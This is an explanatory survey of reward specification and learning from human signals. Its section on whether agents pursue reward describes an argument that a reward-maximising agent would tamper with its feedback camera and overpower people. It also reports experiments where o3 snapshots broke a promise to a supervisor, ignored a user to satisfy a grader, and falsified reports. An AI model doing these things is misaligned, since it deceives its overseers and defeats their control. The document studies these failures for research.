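A formula about b and g needs a labelling function, which determines when b and g are true. For a game on a grid, this may be a list of squares. For a robot, it may be a bump sensor, a camera with an image classifier, or custom code. The automaton and every theorem about it take these labels as given.

In the house, suppose the bump sensor misses the table with probability m. The automaton then rewards the route past the table whenever the sensor misses the bump, so that route is worth 0.8m, while the wet floor is still worth 0.8(1 − p). If p is 0.3 and m is above 0.7, the robot chooses the table. A sensor mounted too low may miss the table every time, in which case the robot will bump it on every trip and the automaton will record each trip as a success. A sensor that missed one bump in ten at random, regardless of location, would do less harm, because the robot could not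 seek out places where it fails.

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, criticise the usual practice of leaving the labelling function as a black box outside the formula. They argue that it invites errors, makes formulas harder to interpret and makes specifications harder to reuse. In their richer logic, the designer writes the condition itself. A warehouse robot that has to find a particular light box might have the condition

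(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² and ID = H123 and weight < 10,

which means that the robot is within a distance r of the box's location, the box has the right label, and it weighs less than 10. A general-purpose solver checks at each step whether the current values satisfy the condition, so nobody has to program a separate detector for it.

The full version of this logic is undecidable, meaning no program can answer every question about its formulas. Olivieri and colleagues therefore drop the feature that compares a variable's present value with its next one, so each remaining condition concerns a single moment. Software can replace each condition with a letter and convert the result into an automaton as before. As the agent acts, the solver checks whether each letter is true.

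A clear specification may still be hard to learn from, because the agent earns nothing until it satisfies the whole formula. In the simulated parking tasks of Olivieri and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm failed completely on the harder formulas. They added two kinds of artificial experience. One replays each step as if the automaton had been in a different state, and the other treats the situation the car actually reached as if it had been the goal. On the hardest task, only the combination of the two learned a successful policy. (Reward shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, is another common remedy.)

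The solver takes over part of the labelling function, but it will reach the wrong answer if the robot misjudges its position or the inventory lists the wrong weight. Many household conditions, such as "the floor is clean" or "the cat is frightened", cannot be written as an inequality between coordinates. The usual solution is a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled. This brings human judgement back into a task that was supposed to be fully written down, but in a form that is easier to check. A designer can test a detector for "clean" on a few hundred photographs without training a robot, which is simpler than finding out whether a single number for overall performance is right.

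### Formulas that hold without affecting behaviour

Even with perfect detectors, an agent can satisfy a formula without ever doing what one of its clauses describes, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. For example, the rule "if there is a spill, then eventually it is mopped up" holds for a robot that never spills anything.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, illustrates this with FrozenLake, a game where an agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. Under an added clause, an agent that enters a square marked "act" must later visit one marked "reset". One successful eight-move path passes through "act" and then "reset", while another of the same length avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, so the usual measures of success cannot distinguish them.

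Bacchiani's test checks whether the recorded path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The path that avoids "act" would, so it satisfies the clause vacuously, but the other path would not. The share of successful runs that pass this test measures how vacuous the clause is for a given policy. A second calculation finds the lowest share that any sufficiently successful policy could have in that environment. If every such policy must avoid "act", the vacuity comes from the map rather than from anything the agent learned.

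Finding out whether a clause influenced training is harder. Bacchiani proves that weakening the clause, training a second agent and comparing the two can be uninformative. If some policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one with certainty, so it is optimal under both. The agents may then differ because they happened to find different, equally good policies. Bacchiani found related problems with such experiments among 173 published formulas. A corrected experiment, which compared two independent objectives, did detect an effect of training.

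A clause can also have no effect because the ordinary task reward already produces the required behaviour, or because the agent has failed to learn the formula at all. In other cases the formula and the task reward conflict, so the policy with the highest reward is not the one that satisfies the formula most often.

Vacuous satisfaction is not always a fault. A robot can obey a rule about mopping up spills by never spilling anything, and most families would prefer that. But such a robot may never have practised mopping, so its perfect record on the formula is no evidence that it would clean up water from a leaking pipe in a new house.

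## The argument that a teaching signal is not the task, and the replies

All three ways of teaching leave a gap between the task and what the agent receives. Critics of teaching by demonstration and feedback build a general argument on that gap:

1. Training changes an agent until its behaviour scores well on the teaching signal, or on a model fitted to the signal.
2. The signal depends on the task, but also on the teacher's skill, beliefs, point of view and habits.
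3. A strong optimiser finds behaviour that scores well because of those other influences.
4. The agent may therefore end up doing something nobody intended.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim about training mostly describes the algorithms. Behavioural cloning increases agreement with the expert, and reinforcement learning increases reward. Some methods, such as quantilisation, deliberately stop short of the highest score.

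The claim that signals depend on more than the task is about people, so it needs evidence about people. Proofs show something narrower, for example that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, or that an evaluator who sees only part of what happens may reward an agent for hiding errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how people often reward the means to a goal as well as the goal itself, which even skilled teachers can do. Suppose someone gives the cleaning robot 1 point for filling a bucket, because mopping usually follows, and 2 points for a mopped floor. Filling the bucket and mopping earns 3 points, but filling four buckets and leaving the floor dirty earns 4.

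The claim about strong optimisers is the easiest to dispute. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every imperfect reward ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round, but training may never reach such a pair. Whether it does depends largely on how widely the agent searches. Suppose the robot draws cleaning plans at random and carries out the one with the highest predicted score. For 999 plans in 1,000, the score is accurate and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The remaining plan is to sweep the dirt under the rug, which scores 10 but is worth 0.

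| Plans compared | Chance of choosing the rug | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

Widening the search helps up to a point, then ruins the result. But if every score were within 0.05 of the truth, the top-scoring plan could never be more than 0.1 worse than the best one, however many plans the robot compared. The premise therefore holds only where the agent can reach badly overrated options, and people have to check for this in each task.

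The conclusion is only that the result may be unintended. Showing that it will be harmful requires further premises, such as Wiener's condition that nobody can intervene in time.

### Written tasks depend on their authors

The same argument applies to a written task, with its author in place of the teacher. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she trains a classifier to recognise them and bases the reward on its output. The robot then encounters lava. Because the classifier was not trained on lava, its output is meaningless and the resulting reward is arbitrary, so the robot may drive straight in.

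Managers face a similar problem, and Steven Kerr described many examples in his 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". In their work on cooperative IRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that employees also have their own desires, whereas the mismatch in AI comes entirely from missing information. If engineers could state the correct reward, they could program it into the machine.

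A written task still has practical advantages. A colleague can read Alice's reward and ask what happens on terrain she hasn't listed. Engineers can test both a written reward and a reward model on invented cases before the robot moves, but they can't work out which cases to try by reading the model's millions of parameters. A written reward also stays the same while the agent learns, unlike one that depends on people's latest answers.

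Engineers can reuse a written task in other environments. The formula "not b until g" led to the right choice however slippery the floor was. But reuse also exposes omissions, as it did when Alice's reward worked well until the terrain changed. Review helps only if the reviewer thinks of something the author missed, and colleagues used to the same terrain may not think of lava either.

### Inverse reward design

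Another reply is that the agent should not take any signal literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to behaviour she would like in the environment she has in mind. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where w̃ holds the weights she wrote, w the weights that express what she really wants, and M̃ is the training environment. The vector φ̃ records how much of each feature, such as grass crossed, a robot following w̃ would collect there on average. The parameter β measures how good she is at designing rewards.

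The robot reasons in four steps.

1. It works out how it would behave in the training environment under the reward Alice wrote.
2. For each candidate for her true reward, it calculates how good that behaviour would be, compared with what she could have achieved by writing something else.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the candidates under which her choice makes sense.
4. In a new environment, it chooses a plan with all the remaining candidates in mind.

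Suppose reaching the target is worth 1 and each step costs 0.1. On the training map, the robot can cross the grass in two steps or follow a dirt path in five. Alice writes a reward that sends it along the dirt path, a route worth 0.5 to her. If she minds the grass enough to subtract 1 for crossing it, the grass route is worth −0.2 and her choice makes sense. If she doesn't mind, the grass route is worth 0.8 and she has chosen the worse one. Suppose also that β is 5, that the two possibilities start out equally likely, and that the only other reward she could have written would have sent the robot across the grass. The robot should then be 84 per cent confident that she minds.

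The robot learns nothing about lava, because the training map had none. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot shouldn't rely on the weight in Alice's reward, even if it is an explicit zero. On a new map, the robot can cross lava in two steps or go round it on dirt in five. It assigns equal probability to three possible weights for lava.

| Route | Lava −1 | Lava 0 | Lava +1 | Average | Worst case |
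|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Round on dirt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that is uncertain about the true reward function still crosses the lava if it maximises the average reward over the possible functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the plan with the best worst-case reward, which leads it around the lava.

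Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding the same amount to every plan's score under one candidate reward doesn't change which plan is best under that candidate, but can change which plan has the best worst case across all candidates. In one set of tests, the best reference point was the average features from the training environment, which makes the agent fall back on familiar behaviour when it is unsure.

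The second step also takes a lot of computation, because the robot must solve a planning problem for each reward Alice could have written. One shortcut is to act as if she had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces in training, and then run maximum-entropy IRL on them. Assuming that Alice is a better designer means using a larger β.

In simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, robots using the method mostly avoided it, even when they received only 50 raw numbers for each square and had no lava detector. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the new map, one sensor's readings for lava matched the target and the other's matched grass, and the robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The method did much worse when Alice's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier labelled each lava square as something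 familiar, sometimes as the target, before the robot could reason about it.

The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer. The method also works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. Without the −1 column, crossing the lava has a worst case of 0.8, and the robot crosses it. The experiments used a simulated designer, and the error model does not allow for the systematic blind spots that real designers may have.

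### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reward design, the robot interprets a reward function that the person has already written. In cooperative IRL, the person also chooses her actions knowing that the robot will learn from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as a game, also called an assistance game, in which the person and the robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The robot should satisfy her desires rather than adopt them as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some.

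In their example, a person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The robot starts out considering all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, and the robot's are worth 4.1 more. When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

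As in the navigation problem with two areas of high reward, a perfect demonstration is not the best way to teach, even if the robot expects one, so designers should expect experienced users to give imperfect demonstrations. In simulations, this kind of teaching worked best when the robot expected moderately noisy behaviour, because a robot that expects pure noise learns nothing and one that expects perfection cannot tell many rewards apart.

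Finding the best pair of policies is easier than in most games with hidden information, because the robot only needs to track the present situation and its beliefs about the reward. But the calculation assumes that both players agree on their policies beforehand. Nobody can program the person to follow hers, and if she makes two staples out of habit, the robot will misread her.

### Every signal as a choice

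Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to almost anything a person does. They treat a signal c as a choice from a set C of things the person could have done. A grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, so that the robot can calculate its reward. The probability of the choice is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

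where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

| Signal | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | either recording | the recorded behaviour |
| Demonstration | any route she could have shown | that route |
| Written reward | any reward she could have written | what the robot does in training under it |
| Instruction | any sentence she could have used | any behaviour that fits the sentence |
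| Off switch | pressing it or not | stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
| Praise or blame | either button | what the robot did, or what she expected |

The meaning of a signal depends on which other signals the teacher could have given. A robot told "do not go into the water" can obey by standing still. But if its owner had wanted it to stand still, she would have said so, and a robot that considers the other instructions she could have given will infer that she did not want this.

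The formula also lets a robot learn from its owner pressing the off switch. Suppose the robot is about to mop round the cat's bed and assigns equal probability to two possible rewards. Under the first, carrying on is worth 2 more than stopping, and under the second it is worth 2 less. If β is 1, the owner would press the switch 12 per cent of the time under the first reward and 88 per cent under the second. A single press raises the probability of the second reward from 50 to 88 per cent. A comparison that favours the second reward equally strongly raises it to 98 per cent, provided the two signals are independent given the reward.

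The robot can also choose which signal to request. In small simulated environments, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at first, when the robot had little information about the reward, and that comparisons were more informative later.

### When the robot is wrong about the options

For most of these signals, the robot has to guess what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging and misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

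Suppose β is 1, a shopper who cares about value would rate the cheap packet better by 2, and one who likes the packaging would rate it worse by 2. One purchase of the other packet makes the robot 88 per cent confident that she likes the packaging, and three make it 99.8 per cent confident. But the purchases are no evidence of which packet she would prefer, because she never considered the cheap one.

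Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in four simulated grids. A simulated person demonstrated a route past lava to a goal, choosing from one set of routes while the robot assumed another. The researchers compared the robot's result with what it would have achieved if it had known the right set. In every category of error, at least half the trials showed no loss. When the person's best route was in both sets, assuming too many options helped by an average of 0.04, and assuming too few hurt by the same amount. They prove that these average effects must cancel out, because swapping the sets turns one error into the other.

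The losses grew when the robot wrongly thought the person could have shown a better route. The average loss was 0.23 if the robot's set of possible routes included all the person's real options and 2.06 if it left some out, with a worst case of 24.7. In one example, the person had only two bad routes and chose the less bad one. The robot's set contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the other bad route. The robot concluded that she liked both lava and long routes, when she disliked both. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst errors less likely but doesn't help in the peanut example.

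Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand. They add that designers of safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, may need to set some constraints in advance.

Treating signals as evidence weakens the original argument, because the agent no longer takes the highest score as its goal. But this approach also depends on direct specification, because a designer has to write down the candidate rewards, the choice set and the value of β. The designer specifies a model of how people reveal what they want, rather than the goal itself. One such model can serve many tasks, and it lets the agent ask questions or act cautiously when the evidence is weak. If the model is wrong, however, the agent can be confidently mistaken about all those tasks.

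### Whether agents pursue reward

In some versions of the argument, an agent trained on a reward will also want the reward itself. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this does not follow. In policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, the reward only determines how training changes the policy. It makes the actions that came before it more or less likely, as the trainer's button does in COACH. The agent can learn this way without representing the reward or valuing it.

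Suppose people reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Training strengthens whatever processes led it to do so. If the robot later discovers a button that controls the reward, it may see no reason to press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons, and a robot that cares about putting rubbish in the bin would not want to be changed in that way.

One might object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, which is why the agent in the coin game could learn to run to the end of the level. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action many times. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in any practice run, there is a 99 per cent chance that it never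 does so in 10,000 runs, in which case training cannot reinforce pressing it.

This reply doesn't rule out unintended behaviour. A vacuum robot that happens to dump some dirt and is rewarded for cleaning it up will become more likely to do the same again, whether or not it has any notion of reward. Turner also limited the argument mainly to agents that learn without using a model of the world to plan ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post prompted by Turner's essay, records an objection from the writer known as gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is most plausible for an agent that predicts the reward from each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest, since such an agent explicitly searches for reward.

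In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an idealised agent of this kind can never distinguish the message that people are satisfied from whatever satisfied them. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument using a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees this number through a camera and receives it as a reward.

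The agent's past rewards matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so they don't show which one determines its reward. A rational agent will test this if it would lose little reward by doing so, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the discount is 0.99, and the agent assigns a 10 per cent probability to the camera hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, an extra 0.4 at every step is worth about 40 in total. If it is wrong, the agent loses at most 0.6 by testing it. The expected gain is therefore about 3.5, so the agent runs the test, receives a 1, and from then on optimises only what the camera sees. It can always use more energy to protect the camera, including from people, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently powerful agent would leave humanity without the energy it needs to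 survive.

The conclusion requires an agent that plans far ahead to maximise reward, takes the camera hypothesis seriously, can interfere with its feedback, and can defeat people who try to stop it. Turner disputes that training will produce an agent whose goal is to maximise reward. The two arguments are compatible, because Cohen and colleagues describe what a reward maximiser would do and Turner describes what training tends to produce. The camera argument applies equally to a written reward if the agent receives that reward through sensors it can reach.

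In 2022 Turner also argued that agents would form other goals before they had any idea of reward. By 2025 Turner had withdrawn that argument, because language models have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model whose main aim is reward. Such a model would have to reliably choose reward over completing the task when it could not do both. Writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the code is not enough to show that aim.

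Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for a weaker form of reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a verifier or a reward model. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who demand honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Setting the grader against the leaders matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wants what the grader rewards.

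They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

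The late snapshot had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. As training went on, the model also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, on average across 14 sets of tasks. Its preferences between the other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed little.

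To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leaders. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The measurement may therefore overstate how much some models favour the grader. A constant bias would not explain why the gap grew during o3's training.

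The experiment counts against the view that reward plays no part in what trained models aim at, but it does not meet Turner's stricter standard, because the model that broke its promise also completed the task. One published transcript comes closer: a user asked for an odd number, a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the late snapshot ignored the user to satisfy the grader. But Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, so it may not be typical. They also leave open whether such a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

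A model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards is hard to correct with more training of the same kind. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the model behaves exactly like one that has learned the task itself, so both receive the same reward.

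## Studies of people as teachers and as writers of rewards

Each way of teaching an agent relies on a model of the person who provides the signal. Treating praise as reward assumes that a trainer's scores can meaningfully be added up. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a demonstrator is only trying to do the task well, and the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that an evaluator compares total rewards. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested such assumptions by asking people to teach or to write rewards. Their studies show how people depart from the assumed model, but are weaker evidence about how a trained agent would behave, because most use a scripted learner or stop once the person has answered.

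### Praise that adds up to a loop

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The map was a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left, and the path ran up two tiles and then right two tiles to the house. The other four tiles were garden. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

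A dog that wants as much reward as possible can exploit sensible-looking feedback by walking in a loop:

1. It goes up, which is correct and earns a reward.
2. It goes up again and earns another.
3. It goes right and earns a third, with the house now one step away.
4. It turns down into the garden and gets a punishment.
5. It goes down again, still in the garden, and gets another.
6. It goes left, out of the garden and back to the start, and earns a reward for leaving.

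If the owner gives 0.5 for every correct step and −0.5 for every wrong one, each lap brings a net gain of 1. With γ at 0.9, walking laps for ever is worth about 2.04, while going straight to the house, where the rewards stop, is worth about 1.72, so the dog never goes indoors.

Most participants gave feedback with this flaw. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single steps by 24 different dogs, which together covered every possible move. For 36 of the 39, the feedback on the six steps of the loop added up to more than zero, and the average total was +1.20. People probably did not mean a scolding to count for more than its place on the scale, because the instructions described the scale as balanced and about nine in ten participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

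Most of the 39 participants fell into two groups of 17. One group rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. The other rewarded any step onto the path, even a step away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by pacing up and down. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it. Only one participant gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximiser.

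People who judge single steps by different dogs have little chance to notice a loop. Ho and colleagues therefore asked another 37 people to train one dog over eight "days", and promised a bonus that depended on how well it did afterwards. The dog followed a script: it wandered at random at first, walked perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The loop earned a net reward from 24 of the 37, with an average of +0.67. The gain was smaller partly because people praised correct steps less as the dog improved, though they didn't stop. Since the script ignored the feedback, nobody saw the dog repeat the loop to collect rewards. Some participants might have changed their feedback if they had.

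Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reanalysed the first experiment. They looked for several possible loops, relying on what each participant had said about dogs' preferences instead of on the numbers. Again, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop. They then repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 who used a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and 35 of the 40 who used only scolding and praise, so it made little difference whether the feedback was physical or verbal.

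In further experiments, people taught programs that learned from their feedback. Some programs maximised the feedback, and others treated it as a sign of which actions were correct. A teacher can break a loop by giving smaller rewards for intermediate steps or by punishing wrong steps more. Across all the experiments, however, Ho and colleagues found a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments to communicate. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found a similar attitude in a different setting, where people expected a punishment that only sends a message to work as well as one that imposes a cost on the recipient.

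These results count against treating praise as reward, but not against feedback in general. A learner that takes praise to mean "that step was correct" could learn the path from the first group's feedback. It would do worse with the second group, who also praised steps away from the house. Ho and colleagues say that neither of their models explains the second group, and suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

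### Feedback that depends on earlier behaviour

People may have praised the dog less as it improved because they were getting tired, so MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment in which fatigue could not explain the change. They told each participant that a dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The dog behaved as described for two runs. On the third run, every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoids the green squares but isn't the shortest.

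On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of that detour received an average of 9.8 after bad runs, −18.3 after alright runs and −10.8 after good ones. The response after bad runs differed clearly from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other.

These numbers contradict TAMER's assumption about feedback and only partly fit COACH's, which is that feedback measures an action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has zero advantage, yet people punished the dog for it. They may have been impatient that the dog still hadn't found the shortest route. Their impatience would do no harm if it made them equally harsh about every action in that position, but feedback on a single step cannot show whether it did.

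### Showing a task and doing it

In cooperative IRL, the best way to teach a task is not always the most efficient way to do it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people depart from the efficient way when they teach, without being coached to. In their first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the "showing" group earned one for how well a partner did after watching them. On the goals where the route mattered, the showing group chose routes that distinguished their goal from the others in an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

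A second experiment, with 58 people, used orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Someone doing the task takes the shortest safe route, which reveals little about the colours it doesn't touch. People showing the task walked over several safe colours, stayed on them even when plain white tiles were available, and went back and forth between them. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points.

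Going back and forth would make no sense for someone who was only trying to reach the goal. Even so, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes an ordinary demonstrator, inferred the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing. It probably helped that Ho and colleagues did not let the algorithm assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Otherwise, the algorithm might have assigned one to the orange tiles when someone kept returning to them.

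A designer could go further and build a robot that expects to be taught. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens when this expectation is wrong. They call a person literal if she just does the task and pedagogic if she chooses her demonstration to teach the robot.

Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass, and starts by treating both answers as equally likely. If the grass is allowed, a route across it is as good as one along the pavement. A literal person then picks either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, it puts the probability that the grass is allowed at one third if it assumes she is literal, and at zero if it assumes she is pedagogic. Wrongly assuming that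 she is teaching makes the robot certain of something she never meant to convey, while wrongly assuming that she is literal only leaves it with a weaker conclusion than it could have drawn.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff. A robot designed for literal people does at least as well with them as any other robot can, and it does at least as well with people who teach as with literal people. So mistaking a lesson for ordinary behaviour never gives a worse result than mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson. The proof assumes that each robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects, and that the person's teaching helps a robot that expects no teaching.

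The routes from the coloured-tile experiment confirmed the prediction. Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot, which expected teaching, did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. In simulations, such a mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, which is not enough to explain the result.

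Giving the robot a model that predicts people better did not help either. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example in which three people don't mind walking on the grass and six do. Of the three, two cross the lawn and one uses a side gate. Of the six, two use the gate and four take the road. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group uses the gate, so a robot that assumes the groups are equally common cannot infer which group a person at the gate belongs to. A less accurate model predicts that two thirds of the people who mind the grass use the gate. With this model, the robot infers that a person at the gate probably minds the grass, which is true of two of the three people there. The worse model leads to better guesses because its error happens to offset the robot's mistake about the sizes of the groups.

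### Training people to fit the model

Engineers can also keep the model and try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with two models of how people compare clips. The usual model assumes people compare the total reward within each clip. The other assumes they compare regret, which is how much value the choices in a clip lose relative to the best possible play.

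The models can make sharply different predictions. In the delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a van loses 1 for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts ten moves away, so that driving straight there is worth 40. In clip A it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. After clip A the rest of the journey is worth 37, for an overall result of 36 and a regret of 4. After clip B the rest is worth 43, for an overall result of 40 and a regret of zero. The model based on totals predicts that people will choose A 88 per cent of the time, while the model based on regret predicts that they will choose B 98 per cent of the time.

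Earlier research had found that people's choices fit the regret model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each model in turn and compared them with control groups.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Choices moved towards totals | Choices moved towards regret | Learned reward improved for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total or regret | 39–43 | yes | yes | both |
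| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes | regret only |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | yes | no | both |
| Reworded the question | 9 | slightly | not reliably | both |

Displaying the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so this only tested whether people can be influenced. Learning to calculate regret and then switching to a new game probably tired people, since they reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to calculate totals. Rewording the question is the easiest change, but its effects are hard to predict. Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question intended to move people towards a third model moved them towards regret instead.

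Apart from the first experiment, the groups were very small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the improvements in learned rewards from graphs, without a statistical test. They had also taught every participant the game's scores, so they knew which reward the algorithm should recover. Developers usually ask for comparisons because nobody can supply such scores, so they would have no direct way to check whether training had changed only how people answered or also what they wanted.

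### Experts who write rewards

Like the dog trainers, experts who write a reward can choose numbers that look right for each step but produce the wrong behaviour when the agent adds them up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty.

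Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise is correct and easy to write, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of the experts added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent. For 16 of the 30, the final reward was invalid, meaning that the best policy under it failed the task in at least some layouts. 25 of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

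One expert reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent walks there, eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty, and walks back hungry and thirsty. It collects 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. On most trips it would do worse, because it would get thirsty before reaching the food. If it stays by the water and keeps drinking, it collects 0.3 on nearly every step, so the best policy is to stay there and never eat.

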